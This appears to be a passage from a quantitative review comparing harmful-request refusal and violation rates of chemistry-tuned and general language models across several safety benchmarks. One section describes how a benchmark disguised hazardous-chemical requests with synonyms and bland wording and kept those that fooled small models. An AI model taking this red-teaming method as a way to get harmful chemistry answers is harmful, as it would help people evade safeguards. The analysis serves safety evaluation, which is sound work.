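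The individual ranks below come from sorting the task scores. Their averages match the published ones if tied models all take the lowest place in the tie.

| Model | Refusal rate | Rank on refusal | Rank on toxicity | Rank on laboratory safety | Average rank, chemistry L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.2% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 22 | 10 | 1 | 11.00 |
| Mistral-7B-Inst | 10.8% | 12 | 8 | 19 | 13.00 |
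| ChemDFM-13B | 3.7% | 17 | 10 | 16 | 14.33 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 45.4% | 5 | 15 | 25 | 15.00 |
| ChemLLM-20B | 0% | 26 | 18 | 23 | 22.33 |
| LlaSMol-Mistral-7B | 0% | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26.00 |

Llama2-13B-Chat refused 206 harmful questions and ChemDFM refused 17, but ChemDFM has the better average across the three tasks. Llama2-13B-Chat lost its advantage on the laboratory safety exam, where it got 36% right and came second to last. GPT-4o ranks above both because it did best on that exam. Two of the three tasks measure knowledge of hazards, and together they outweigh the one that measures refusal. Those two tasks may also penalise caution, because a model that declined to answer a question about storing a dangerous reagent would be marked wrong.

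Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The models ranked 14 to 26, half of the 26 tested, all refused between 0% and 4.4% of the harmful questions. Further up, Llama3-70B-Inst at 57.9% and Llama2-13B-Chat at 45.4% are only one place apart.

Another problem with the toxicity ranks is that the models don't seem to have answered the same questions. A percentage given to two decimal places is possible only for certain numbers of questions. GPT-4o's toxicity accuracy of 37.40% equals 46 out of 123, and no whole number out of 870 gives that figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 60.57% equals 527 out of 870, and no whole number out of 123 fits. By this arithmetic, six general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen-Max, Qwen2-72B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3-70B) answered the full sets of 870 toxicity and 531 laboratory questions. The other models' scores fit 123 toxicity and 237 laboratory questions.

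The smaller toxicity set looks harder. All six models tested on the full set scored between 54% and 62%, while none tested on the smaller set scored above 39%. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, appears to beat GPT-4o by 18 points, which is hard to believe. The smaller set may contain only multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets about a quarter right, while the full set also has yes-or-no questions. With three worked examples, GPT-4o's score rose to 58.9%, which matches 512 correct answers out of 870, so much of the apparent benefit of the examples could come from a change of question set.

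The problem doesn't affect the refusal rates, because they all fit 454. It probably makes the average rank on L4 worse than it should be for GPT-4o and any other model with the smaller set, including the chemistry models.

### The size of the gap

The refusal gap depends on which assistant the chemistry models are set against. Llama3-8B-Inst is a natural small open one, since it is about the same size as ChemLLM-7B and LlaSMol. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest refusal rate of the proprietary models. With $r_A$ and $r_C$ for the two refusal rates, as before, and $n = 454$ questions, a rough 95% interval for the gap is

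$$(r_A - r_C) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_A(1 - r_A)}{n} + \frac{r_C(1 - r_C)}{n}}.$$

The gap between ChemDFM and Llama3-8B-Inst is 43.6 − 3.7 = 39.9 points. Its standard error is about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval is 39.9 ± 4.9, or roughly 35 to 45 points.

| Model | Gap to Llama3-8B-Inst (points) | Gap to Gemini 1.5 Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-13B | 39.9 ± 4.9 | 78.2 ± 3.9 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 42.1 ± 4.7 | 80.4 ± 3.7 |
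| ChemLLM-20B | 43.6 ± 4.6 | 81.9 ± 3.5 |
| LlaSMol-Mistral-7B | 43.6 ± 4.6 | 81.9 ± 3.5 |
| MolInst-Llama3-8B | 42.1 ± 4.7 | 80.4 ± 3.7 |
| SciGLM-6B | 43.6 ± 4.6 | 81.9 ± 3.5 |
| Galactica-6.7B | 39.6 ± 4.9 | 78.0 ± 4.0 |
| Galactica-30B | 42.5 ± 4.7 | 80.8 ± 3.7 |

The rows are nearly identical because every chemistry model's refusal rate is close to zero, so each gap nearly equals the assistant's own refusal rate. The differences between the chemistry models are small compared with the 38-point difference between the two assistants. ChemDFM refused 17 questions and LlaSMol refused none, but this matters little in practice because both answered at least 96% of the questions.

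The formula sets the true refusal rate at exactly zero for the models that refused nothing, but zero refusals in 454 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. Allowing for this hardly changes the gaps.

A more serious limit is that the intervals account only for chance in which chemicals were tested. GPT-4o wrote the questions to one pattern, so they differ mainly in the name of the chemical, and 454 of them carry less information than 454 varied requests would. A model that tends to answer that pattern will answer it hundreds of times. The intervals also leave out errors by the judge, whose accuracy on these answers nobody has published. The data can't support a claim much more precise than "about 40 points behind Llama3-8B-Inst on requests of this kind".

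Feng and colleagues compare chemistry models with general ones twice, both times on ability. ChemDFM clearly beat Llama2-13B-Chat, with an average rank of 14.8 against 19.6 over all subjects and levels, and LlaSMol beat Mistral-7B-Inst on chemistry knowledge and design tasks. They take this as a sign that further training on scientific text is promising. But ChemDFM refused harmful chemistry questions less often than Llama2-13B-Chat, by 41.6 points, and LlaSMol refused them less often than Mistral-7B-Inst, by 10.8 points. These are not matched comparisons, because neither chat model is the chemistry model's parent. MolInst-Llama3-8B is the only chemistry model here whose parent was also tested.

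### The age of the results

The general assistants in SciKnowEval date from 2023 and 2024. Its versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are from May and June 2024, and their developers have replaced both several times since. The assistants' refusal rates, and the gaps measured against them, are therefore out of date.

Feng and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 1,775 questions that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong. Both did better than GPT-4o on the safety level, though they could still give harmful answers about less common toxic substances. Not all later assistants are strict. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 gave harmful responses to 50.3% of their requests and DeepSeek-R1 to 84.9%, across all six sciences they covered. They used different requests and a different judge, so their figures can't be added to the SciKnowEval table.

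The chemistry models are out of date too. SciKnowEval tested the original 13B ChemDFM and has no results for versions 1.5 or 2.0.

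## How the gap changes with the comparison model

In SciKnowEval, the chemistry models refused almost nothing, so the gap was little more than the refusal rate of the general assistant chosen for comparison. In SoSBench, a set of 3,000 harmful science requests from Jiang and colleagues, the chemistry model ChemDFM-v1.5-8B instead fell in the middle of the field, breaking the policy on 45.4% of the chemistry requests. Of the 26 general models in the main results (some counted twice, with and without extended reasoning), 15 broke it less often and 11 more often. Depending on the comparison model, ChemDFM's violation rate was from 35 percentage points higher to 45 points lower.

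### Where the requests come from

Jiang and colleagues based their 500 chemistry requests on NFPA 704, the US National Fire Protection Association's standard for hazard labels, which rates chemicals from 0 to 4 for health, flammability and instability. They used only the flammability and instability chapters and took the chemicals with the top rating, so this set covers chemicals that burn or explode and leaves out poisons that do neither. Controlled drugs are in the pharmacology set, which draws on a list from the National Institute on Drug Abuse and a federal drug schedule. "Harmful chemistry" therefore means something different here than in SciKnowEval, where a chemical could qualify by causing cancer.

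For each chemical, the team collected other names from the public database PubChem, including formulas, trade names and street names. One well-known explosive had 91 listed synonyms. The team deleted registry numbers and harmless variants by hand.

A language model then wrote each new request from an existing request, one chemical name, a note on why the chemical is hazardous and some sample requests. The new request had to contain the name, avoid alarming vocabulary, and seem innocent to a layperson but harmful to an expert. A model under test therefore has to identify the chemical rather than rely on warning words.

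Some of the results come from requests whose harmfulness is debatable. The chemistry example in the paper asks in bland terms about a device that uses a common industrial gas, and DeepSeek-R1 treated it as an engineering problem and included a long list of safety precautions. An expert might well suspect the asker, but an engineer could have sent the same question.

The last step was a filter. Jiang and colleagues ran the requests through three small general models, one of them a Llama-3.1-8B, and dropped any request that none of the three answered harmfully. Requests that did get harmful answers also had a better chance of becoming the starting point for further rewriting. If $s(p)$ is the number of the three models that answered request $p$ harmfully, the program picked $p$ from the set $P(t)$ of requests about chemical $t$ with probability

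$$\Pr(p \mid t) = \frac{s(p) + 1}{\sum_{p' \in P(t)} (s(p') + 1)}.$$

The program was three times as likely to pick a request that had worked on two models as one that had worked on none. It gave priority to chemicals for which no request had yet worked on all three models. The team drew the final 500 per subject from the resulting pool and inspected them by hand.

### Gaps of both signs

GPT-5 judged the answers, and an answer that went along with the harmful aim counted as a violation even if it contained no instructions. GPT-5 also read a model's reasoning where the model showed it. Each model gave one answer per request, at a temperature of 0 where the developer allowed it, with a limit of 512 tokens for ordinary models and 5,120 for reasoning models.

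The table gives each assistant's violation rate on the 500 chemistry requests and the gap for two science models, ChemDFM-v1.5-8B and Intern-S1, whose own rate was 63.8%. The ranges are rough 95% intervals from the same formula as for SciKnowEval, with $n = 500$.

| General assistant | Violation rate | ChemDFM-v1.5-8B gap (points) | Intern-S1 gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.2% | +33.2 ± 5.2 | +51.6 ± 5.1 |
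| Claude 4.1 Opus | 12.8% | +32.6 ± 5.3 | +51.0 ± 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.4% | +20.0 ± 5.8 | +38.4 ± 5.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 43.6% | +1.8 ± 6.2 | +20.2 ± 6.1 |
| Llama-405B | 46.8% | −1.4 ± 6.2 | +17.0 ± 6.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.0% | −8.6 ± 6.2 | +9.8 ± 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.0% | −10.6 ± 6.2 | +7.8 ± 6.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | −19.2 ± 6.1 | −0.8 ± 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | −38.0 ± 5.4 | −19.6 ± 5.3 |

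Against GPT-5, for example, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.454 \times 0.546}{500} + \frac{0.122 \times 0.878}{500}} \approx 0.027,$$

and 1.96 times this gives the 5.2 points in the first row. ChemDFM is clearly less safe than GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus on these requests, indistinguishable from Llama-405B, and somewhat safer than Llama-3.3-70B, which has about nine times as many parameters.

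Jiang and colleagues conclude that models with domain expertise "are not safer than general-purpose models". This is fair for the specialist models as a group, since the other five all had higher violation rates in chemistry than ChemDFM, up to 89.0%. But it doesn't mean that specialists are less safe than any given assistant. Averaging the assistants gives a violation rate of about 42% and a gap of about 4 points for ChemDFM, but that average depends on which models the team included. Six of the 26 entries are Claude models, and only two are Google's Gemini models.

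The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is uneven because R1 prints its reasoning, and harmful detail there counts against it unless the final answer clearly refuses. ChemDFM-v1.5 prints no reasoning, so it has one fewer way to fail. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that answers directly, had a rate of 60.0%. Using it instead would make the gap about −15 points rather than −38.

Judge error could also account for part of the large positive gaps. In the human check, the GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged 31% of the safe answers from six general models. At that rate, even a model with no violations would score about 31%, yet GPT-5 scored 12.2%. The judge must therefore make far fewer mistakes on GPT-5's safe answers, presumably because many of them are plain refusals. ChemDFM's safe answers may be less clear-cut. Suppose the judge catches 98% of violations from both models but wrongly flags 31% of ChemDFM's safe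 answers and 5% of GPT-5's. The true violation rates would then be about 21% and 8%, and the gap would be 14 points, not 33. These error rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for ChemDFM. Possible bias toward GPT-5, the judge's own model, is a smaller concern because Claude 4.1 Opus scored nearly the same.

### Why a paired analysis would be better

The interval formula assumes that the two models were given separate sets of requests, but both were given the same 500. Their results are probably positively correlated, because some requests are so obviously harmful that most models refuse them, while others are disguised well enough that nearly all models comply.

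A paired analysis uses this. Let $b$ be the number of requests on which only ChemDFM broke the policy, and $c$ the number on which only the assistant did. Requests on which both models did the same thing drop out of the comparison. The gap is $(b - c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}.$$

ChemDFM broke the policy on 227 requests and Llama-3.3-70B on 270, so $b - c = -43$ however much the two sets of requests overlap. The interval does depend on the overlap. If the two models' answers were unrelated, only one model would break the policy on about 252 requests, and the interval would be ±6.2 points, as in the table. If there were only 143 such requests, for example 50 where only ChemDFM broke the policy and 93 where only Llama did, the interval would narrow to ±4.6. If every ChemDFM violation were also a Llama violation, which is the greatest possible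 overlap, it would be ±2.5.

The gap stays at −8.6 points throughout. Pairing matters most for close comparisons, such as the one with Llama-405B, where an uncertainty of ±6.2 points is too wide to conclude much. Pairing requires the verdict on each request, but the published tables give only totals.

Neither method accounts for repetition in the set. Many of the 500 requests concern the same chemical under different names, so they are less informative than requests about 500 different chemicals. All the intervals above are therefore somewhat too narrow for claims about flammable and explosive chemicals in general.

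### The same two models in other subjects

The negative gap against Llama-3.3-70B is mostly confined to chemistry.

| Subject | ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gap to Llama-3.3-70B (points) | Gap to GPT-5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 55.0% | 40.8% | +14.2 | +44.2 |
| Chemistry | 45.4% | 54.0% | −8.6 | +33.2 |
| Medicine | 66.8% | 54.6% | +12.2 | +33.6 |
| Pharmacology | 88.0% | 81.2% | +6.8 | +46.2 |
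| Physics | 50.6% | 51.6% | −1.0 | +40.2 |
| Psychology | 50.0% | 44.6% | +5.4 | +35.8 |
| All six | 59.3% | 54.5% | +4.8 | +38.9 |

Over all 3,000 requests, ChemDFM is about 5 points less safe than Llama-3.3-70B, with an interval of roughly ±2.5. The gap is +6.8 ± 4.5 points on the pharmacology requests, which matter for a chemistry model because they include making specific controlled drugs, and that is chemistry by any ordinary definition. Whether ChemDFM is safer than Llama-3.3-70B "in chemistry" therefore depends on whether drug synthesis is counted.

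ChemDFM had its lowest violation rate in chemistry, the subject it was trained on. This might be because it recognises dangerous compounds under unfamiliar names. It might equally be because it failed to recognise some names, misread the question and gave a harmless answer, which the rules count as safe. Violation rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### A test tilted against small assistants

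SoSBench kept only requests that got a harmful answer from at least one of three small general models. This filter affects every comparison in SoSBench, but to different degrees. It makes small general assistants look worse than they would on the original pool of requests.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that a chemistry model and each of the three filter models would break the policy on 30% of the original requests, all independently of one another. The chance that at least one filter model does so is

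$$1 - 0.7^3 = 0.657,$$

so about two thirds of the requests survive. On those, a filter model's rate is 0.30/0.657, or about 46%. The chemistry model's rate is still 30%. Testing the filter model as the comparison assistant would then give a gap of −16 points between two models that were equally safe to begin with.

Real models aren't independent, because a request that fools one small model tends to fool others. The filter therefore also raises the chemistry model's rate, but by less. ChemDFM-v1.5 comes from the Llama 3 family, like one of the filter models, and probably shares some of the effect. The filter should affect an assistant unrelated to the filter models less than it affects one of them. It is hard to guess where Llama-3.3-70B falls, since it has the same developer as one filter model but is much larger. Some of Llama-3.3-70B's 8.6-point disadvantage against ChemDFM may come from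 the filter.

The main tables don't include a general assistant the same size as ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, which would be the obvious comparison. The closest substitute is a separate analysis of model size, which gives violation rates over all six subjects of 83.0% for the 4B version of Gemma 3, 79.6% for the 12B version and 92.5% for an 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. ChemDFM's rate is 59.3%, which is 20 to 33 points lower. But the filter distorts these comparisons most, and the 8B model prints its reasoning. None of the three models shows how a strongly safety-trained 8B assistant would do. In SciKnowEval, Llama3-8B-Inst refused far more often than the original ChemDFM, and its result on SoSBench's requests would be more useful than most of the rows in the published tables.

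### Two 8B models without chemistry training

Two of the other specialist models are the same size as ChemDFM-v1.5 and also descend from Llama 3 models. Med-LLaMA3-8B, a medical model, broke the policy on 78.8% of the chemistry requests, and PsychoCounsel-Llama3-8B, a counselling model, on 59.2%. ChemDFM's rate was 33.4 ± 5.6 points lower than the medical model's and 13.8 ± 6.1 points lower than the counselling model's. The three models' histories don't support concluding from these gaps that chemistry training does less damage than training in medicine or counselling.

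YBXL's *Model Card for Med-LLaMA3-8B* describes continued pre-training of LLaMA3-8B on medical books, papers, clinical guidelines and a small amount of general text, but mentions no instruction tuning or safety training. If the card is complete, Med-LLaMA3-8B is a text predictor that was never trained as an assistant, although Jiang and colleagues discuss it as an assistant with too little safety training. ChemDFM-v1.5, according to OpenDFM, also began as the base version of LLaMA-3-8B, but its developers added instruction tuning. The 33-point difference could therefore depend mostly on whether the models had any instruction tuning, and little on whether they were trained on medicine or chemistry.

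Psychotherapy-LLM's *PsychoCounsel Llama3 8B* describes PsychoCounsel-Llama3-8B as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with further preference training on 36,000 pairs of answers, matched to the preferences of professional psychotherapists. Although its parent was a chat model, it did worse on chemistry requests than ChemDFM, whose parent was a base model. One reason may be that a Llama-3.1-8B helped filter the requests, and PsychoCounsel descends from a model of that family. The counselling preferences might also reward sympathetic engagement over refusal. Without the parent's score on these requests, it isn't possible to say whether the preference training raised the violation rate.

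On SoSBench's requests, a chemistry-tuned 8B model had a lower violation rate than two non-chemistry 8B relatives. This shows only that a high violation rate in chemistry doesn't require chemistry training.

### ChemDFM's score under an earlier judge

The first version of the SoSBench paper gives a lower figure for ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, 34.2% instead of 45.4%. That version used GPT-4.1 as the judge, with much shorter instructions. The judge checked whether the reply to a harmful request was informative, and it counted replies as safe if they seemed to show no understanding of the terminology. The final rules are stricter on this point, because adopting the harmful aim is enough to count as a violation.

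| Model | Chemistry, first version | Chemistry, final version | ChemDFM gap, first version (points) | ChemDFM gap, final version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | 34.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| o3 | 10.8% | 15.2% | +23.4 | +30.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 25.4% | +16.4 | +20.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.6% | 43.6% | −5.4 | +1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.6% | 54.0% | −12.4 | −8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.4% | 83.4% | −31.2 | −38.0 |
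| PsychoCounsel-Llama3-8B | 54.0% | 59.2% | −19.8 | −13.8 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 42.2% | 78.8% | −8.0 | −33.4 |

Every rate in the table rose under the newer judge. ChemDFM's rose by 11 points. Of the 23 general models that appear in both versions, 17 had smaller increases of 4 to 9 points, so ChemDFM looks slightly worse relative to them. The other six, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, had increases of 14 to 40 points, so ChemDFM looks better relative to them. The gaps between ChemDFM and the strictest and most permissive assistants kept the same sign. Llama-4-Scout went from just above ChemDFM to just below it, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

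Med-LLaMA3-8B's rate changed far more between versions than any other specialist's. In the first version it was the safest of the five tested, with a rate of 36.4% over all subjects against 52.9% for ChemDFM. In the final version its rate is 75.2% and ChemDFM's is 59.3%. The change in judging rules could explain this if Med-LLaMA3 tends to go along with a request without giving much useful information, as a text predictor might, because the older judge would pass many such answers and the newer one would flag them.

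The judge may not be responsible for every change, because the team could also have collected new answers. Qwen3-235B's chemistry rate rose from 35.8% to 76.0%, and it is hard to see why a stricter judge would affect it so much more than Qwen2.5-72B, which rose by less than 6 points. The final paper's conclusion also still gives DeepSeek-R1's violation rate over all subjects as 79.1%, the first version's number, while its own table has 84.9%. Anyone who cites a gap from SoSBench should therefore say which version it comes from.

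## Whether the studies agree

SciKnowEval and SoSBench appear to contradict each other about ChemDFM. In SciKnowEval, ChemDFM refused almost no harmful chemistry requests and scored about 40 points lower than Llama3-8B-Inst. In SoSBench, it was somewhat safer than Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger assistant. Three other studies have compared chemistry or science models with general assistants, and how well the five agree depends on which claim is being compared.

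Two studies agree on the sign of the gap if both find chemistry models less safe than general assistants, or both find them safer. They agree on order if they rank the models they share in the same way. They agree on size if their gaps differ by no more than chance would produce. For gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$ with standard errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, chance is an unlikely explanation when

$$|g_1 - g_2| > 1.96\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2}.$$

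Gaps of 5 and 90 points have the same sign, but nobody would call them the same result.

### Requests about weapons and drugs

*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) compared four science models with three general assistants. SciKnowEval also tested SciGLM-6B and smaller versions of Galactica-120B. Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained FORGE-L, a 25.6-billion-parameter model, on scientific articles, and two of the three SciTrust researchers helped build it. Darwin1.5-7B, a materials science and chemistry model, is based on LLaMA-7B.

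The harmful requests come from HarmBench, a public collection for safety testing. Herron and colleagues used its "contextual" part, in which a passage of background text accompanies each request, and measured the attack success rate. They don't name the judge or give the number of requests in their methods section, but the percentages imply there were 28. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 3.57% is 1 in 28. The team ran o4-mini and Claude once and the other models four times, and the other models' rates all match whole numbers of answers out of 112, which is four times 28.

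The last two columns below give accuracy on the chemical part of WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Models saw no worked examples for the first of these columns and two for the second. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Kind | Harmful answers | Attack success rate | Exam, no examples | Exam, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | general | 0 of 28 | 0% | 72% | – |
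| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general | 1 of 28 | 3.6% | 69% | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | general | 16 of 112 | 14.3% | 50% | 66% |
| Darwin1.5-7B | science | 16 of 112 | 14.3% | 16% | 27% |
| Galactica-120B | science | 63 of 112 | 56.3% | 45% | 41% |
| FORGE-L | science | 78 of 112 | 69.6% | 13% | 24% |
| SciGLM-6B | science | 103 of 112 | 92.0% | 39% | 43% |

Herron and colleagues report a large "±" value beside each rate, such as 3.57% ± 18.90% for Claude. This value is the spread of single yes-or-no results, not a margin of error for the rate. A rough 95% interval can be calculated by treating the sample as 28 requests, since repeating the same 28 adds little information. Galactica-120B is then 42 ± 22 percentage points less safe than Llama 4 Scout. Darwin is 11 ± 15 points less safe than Claude, so those two may not differ. The measured rate for o4-mini is zero, but its true rate could be as high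 as about 10%.

The category "Chemical & Biological Weapons/Drugs" has no separate figure for chemistry. The chemistry part must have fewer than 28 requests, possibly far fewer. Mixing in biology requests probably widens the gap too, since in SciKnowEval the general models refused biology requests much more often than chemistry requests, while several science models refused neither.

The exam scores make the high attack success rates look less alarming. FORGE-L did no better than guessing on hazardous chemistry, yet the judge counted 70% of its answers as successful attacks. It seems to have gone along with requests that it could do little to fulfil. Some of its low exam score may come from failing to answer in the expected format, since ignorance alone is unlikely to produce scores well below 25%. Darwin's low attack rate could have a similar cause, because a model that writes incoherent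 answers will rarely give a harmful one. GPT-4o gave Darwin's answers to the study's open-ended logic questions an average score of zero.

The gap mostly reversed on HarmBench's cybercrime requests, where the attack success rate was 53% for Llama 4 Scout and 41% for Claude, but 17% for Galactica and FORGE-L and 6% for Darwin. Herron and colleagues suggest that Darwin and Galactica may know little about cybercrime. If they are right, Darwin's apparently good result on weapons and drugs may also reflect a lack of knowledge.

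### Two studies with less detail

*SciSafeEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on chemistry, biology, medicine and physics, in ordinary language and in notations for molecules, proteins and genes. The tests were run with and without worked examples, with step-by-step reasoning, and with jailbreaks. Herron and colleagues count 31,840 samples and report that most models showed limited safety, with general models safer than domain-specific ones. This supports the view that chemistry-tuned models refuse less often, but doesn't show by how much. Zhu and colleagues describe SciSafeEval's tasks as relatively low-hazard, such as retrieving or classifying basic knowledge, so a model that answers them may be doing nothing wrong.

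*SafeMol* (2026) measured how often two models that can read a molecule's structure as a graph as well as text, Omni-Mol v2 and ReactXT, attempted harmful requests before and after safety training. Omni-Mol's attempt rate fell by 50 percentage points in one input setting and 90 in the other, and ReactXT's fell by 74 and 34. A rate can't fall by more than its starting value, so before the training each model attempted at least that percentage of the requests in each setting.

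GPT-4o attempted 64% of the requests. In their worse settings, Omni-Mol was at least 26 points less safe than GPT-4o, and ReactXT at least 10 points less safe. In their better settings, it is unclear whether either model was more or less safe than GPT-4o. All of these percentages are even, which would fit a set of 50 requests, so the margins of error are probably wide.

The other comparison model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempted none of the harmful requests, but it also scored 37% and 100% on two measures of excessive refusal and was nearly useless on molecular tasks. A 90-point gap to this model is therefore a poor guide to how much safer a usable assistant would be.

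### The sign of the gap

In the table, positive gaps mean that the chemistry or science model is less safe, and a dash leaves a point open.

| Study | Harmful requests | Chemistry or science models | General models | Judge | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 454 on making listed hazardous chemicals | ChemDFM-13B, ChemLLM-7B and 20B, LlaSMol, MolInst-Llama3, SciGLM-6B, Galactica-6.7B and 30B | 18, from 2023 and 2024 | probably GPT-4o | +78 to +82 against Gemini 1.5 Pro; +40 to +44 against Llama3-8B-Inst; −2 to +2 against GPT-4o |
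| Jiang and colleagues | 500 on flammable and explosive chemicals | ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, Intern-S1 | 26 entries | GPT-5 with written rules | ChemDFM: +33 against GPT-5, +20 against GPT-4o, −38 against DeepSeek-R1; Intern-S1: +52, +38 and −20 |
| Herron and colleagues | 28 on chemical and biological weapons and drugs | SciGLM-6B, Galactica-120B, FORGE-L, Darwin1.5-7B | 3 | not named | +14 to +92 against o4-mini; +11 to +88 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet; 0 to +78 against Llama 4 Scout |
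| *SafeMol* | probably 50 | Omni-Mol v2, ReactXT | GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | – | at least +26 and +10 against GPT-4o, in each model's worse setting |
| Li and colleagues | 31,840 samples over four sciences | – | – | a language model, according to Zhu and colleagues | positive; size not given |

In the four studies with figures, every chemistry or science model in the table was less safe than the strictest assistant it was tested against. In SciKnowEval, at least 14 of the 18 general models refused more often than all eight science models. In SciTrust 2.0, the science model was less safe than the general assistant in 11 of the 12 pairs, and Darwin and Llama 4 Scout tied in the other.

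Chemistry models can refuse harmful requests as often as, or more often than, permissive assistants such as GPT-4o in SciKnowEval or DeepSeek-R1 in SoSBench. A claim that chemistry models are less safe than general assistants therefore needs a named assistant, or at least a description such as "the strictest available".

The researchers' summaries agree more closely than their numbers. Jiang and colleagues call open, domain-specialised models "markedly underaligned", and Herron and colleagues conclude that general models did better on every dimension they tested. Neither summary accounts for the results that go against this pattern, which are ChemDFM's against DeepSeek-R1 in one study and those on cybercrime in the other.

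### The order of the models

Only one science model, SciGLM-6B, has figures from two studies, so we cannot check whether the studies would rank chemistry models the same way. Several general assistants appear in more than one study. The percentages below are all shares of unsafe results, though each study defines "unsafe" differently.

| Assistant | SciKnowEval (not refused) | SoSBench (violations) | SciTrust 2.0 (successful attacks) | SafeMol (attempts) |
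|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 25.4% | – | 64% |
| Llama 3 70B (version 3.3 in SoSBench) | 42.1% | 54.0% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 43.6% | 14.3% | – |

The 70B Llama model was far safer than GPT-4o in SciKnowEval and much less safe in SOSBench. Differences between model versions may explain part of this, but the way Jiang and colleagues selected the SOSBench requests probably contributed. They filtered the requests with three small models, listed on the project page as Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which biases the set against those three model families but not against GPT-4o. SciKnowEval may be biased the other way, because GPT-4o wrote the questions and may have treated its own wording as harmless, though that is a guess.

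OpenAI's later models also rank differently in the two studies. GPT-5 was among the strictest models in SoSBench, with violations on 12.2% of the chemistry requests, while Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 refused only 16% of their requests. The studies tested different releases and used different kinds of tests. Zhu and colleagues used tasks with a fixed correct answer, such as multiple-choice questions and molecule generation, which a model may treat as exam questions and refuse less often.

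The instability matters because it can change whether a chemistry model scores as safer or less safe than the assistant. If GPT-4o ranks near the bottom for safety in one test and near the top in another, the same chemistry model can be safer than GPT-4o in the first and less safe in the second.

### The size of the gap

GPT-4o is the best candidate for a common baseline, since three of the studies tested it. ChemDFM-13B was 2.2 ± 2.1 points safer than GPT-4o in SciKnowEval, and ChemDFM-v1.5-8B was 20.0 ± 5.8 points less safe in SoSBench. Those gaps differ by 22 ± 6 points, far more than chance would produce.

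The gap differs between studies partly because it can't be larger than the share of requests that the general assistant handles safely. For GPT-4o, that share was 1.5% in SciKnowEval and 74.6% in SoSBench.

Dividing the gap by its largest possible value puts the studies on a more equal footing. With $r_A$ and $r_C$ as the shares of requests that the assistant and the chemistry model handle safely, the relative gap is

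$$\frac{r_A - r_C}{r_A} = 1 - \frac{r_C}{r_A}.$$

The figure is 100% if the chemistry model handles no harmful requests safely and 0% if it is as safe as the assistant. The figure is meaningless when the assistant refuses almost nothing, so the table leaves out GPT-4o in SciKnowEval.

| Model | Study | Assistant | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciGLM-6B | SciKnowEval | Llama3-8B-Inst | 43.6 | 100% |
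| SciGLM-6B | SciKnowEval | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 | 100% |
| SciGLM-6B | SciTrust 2.0 | Llama 4 Scout | 77.7 | 91% |
| SciGLM-6B | SciTrust 2.0 | o4-mini | 92.0 | 92% |
| ChemDFM-13B | SciKnowEval | Llama3-8B-Inst | 39.9 | 91% |
| ChemDFM-13B | SciKnowEval | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.2 | 95% |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | SoSBench | GPT-4o | 20.0 | 27% |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | SoSBench | GPT-5 | 33.2 | 38% |
| Intern-S1 | SoSBench | GPT-4o | 38.4 | 51% |
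| Intern-S1 | SoSBench | GPT-5 | 51.6 | 59% |

SciGLM's refusal rate is 44 to 92 percentage points lower than those of general assistants, but the relative reduction is always between 91% and 100%. Two teams using different requests and different comparison assistants therefore agree that SciGLM refuses almost nothing. This is the best-replicated result in this literature, but it covers only one model, and one team used just 28 requests that mix chemistry with biology.

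The relative gaps for ChemDFM don't agree in this way, and are much smaller in SoSBench than in SciKnowEval. Several differences in design could be responsible. Unlike SciKnowEval, SoSBench can give a model credit for a harmless answer that isn't a refusal. The two studies also used different versions of ChemDFM.

The studies also cover different chemical hazards, and Zhu and colleagues group them differently from the others. Their chemistry requests are about toxic compounds, such as making them from common materials or increasing their toxicity, while drug synthesis falls under medicine and more powerful explosives under materials science. A model could refuse requests in one of these groups more often than in another, so we should expect some disagreement about the size of the difference in refusal rates even with perfect judges.

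### Two models called ChemDFM

SciKnowEval tested ChemDFM-13B, while SoSBench tested ChemDFM-v1.5-8B, which has a different parent model. The two models share a name, a developer and a broad training recipe, but no weights, so the 45.4% violation rate in SoSBench is not evidence for or against the 3.7% refusal rate in SciKnowEval.

With two models and two sets of requests there are four possible tests, and the published results cover only two of them:

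| | SciKnowEval's 454 requests | SoSBench's 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM-13B | 3.7% refused | – |
| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | – | 45.4% violations |

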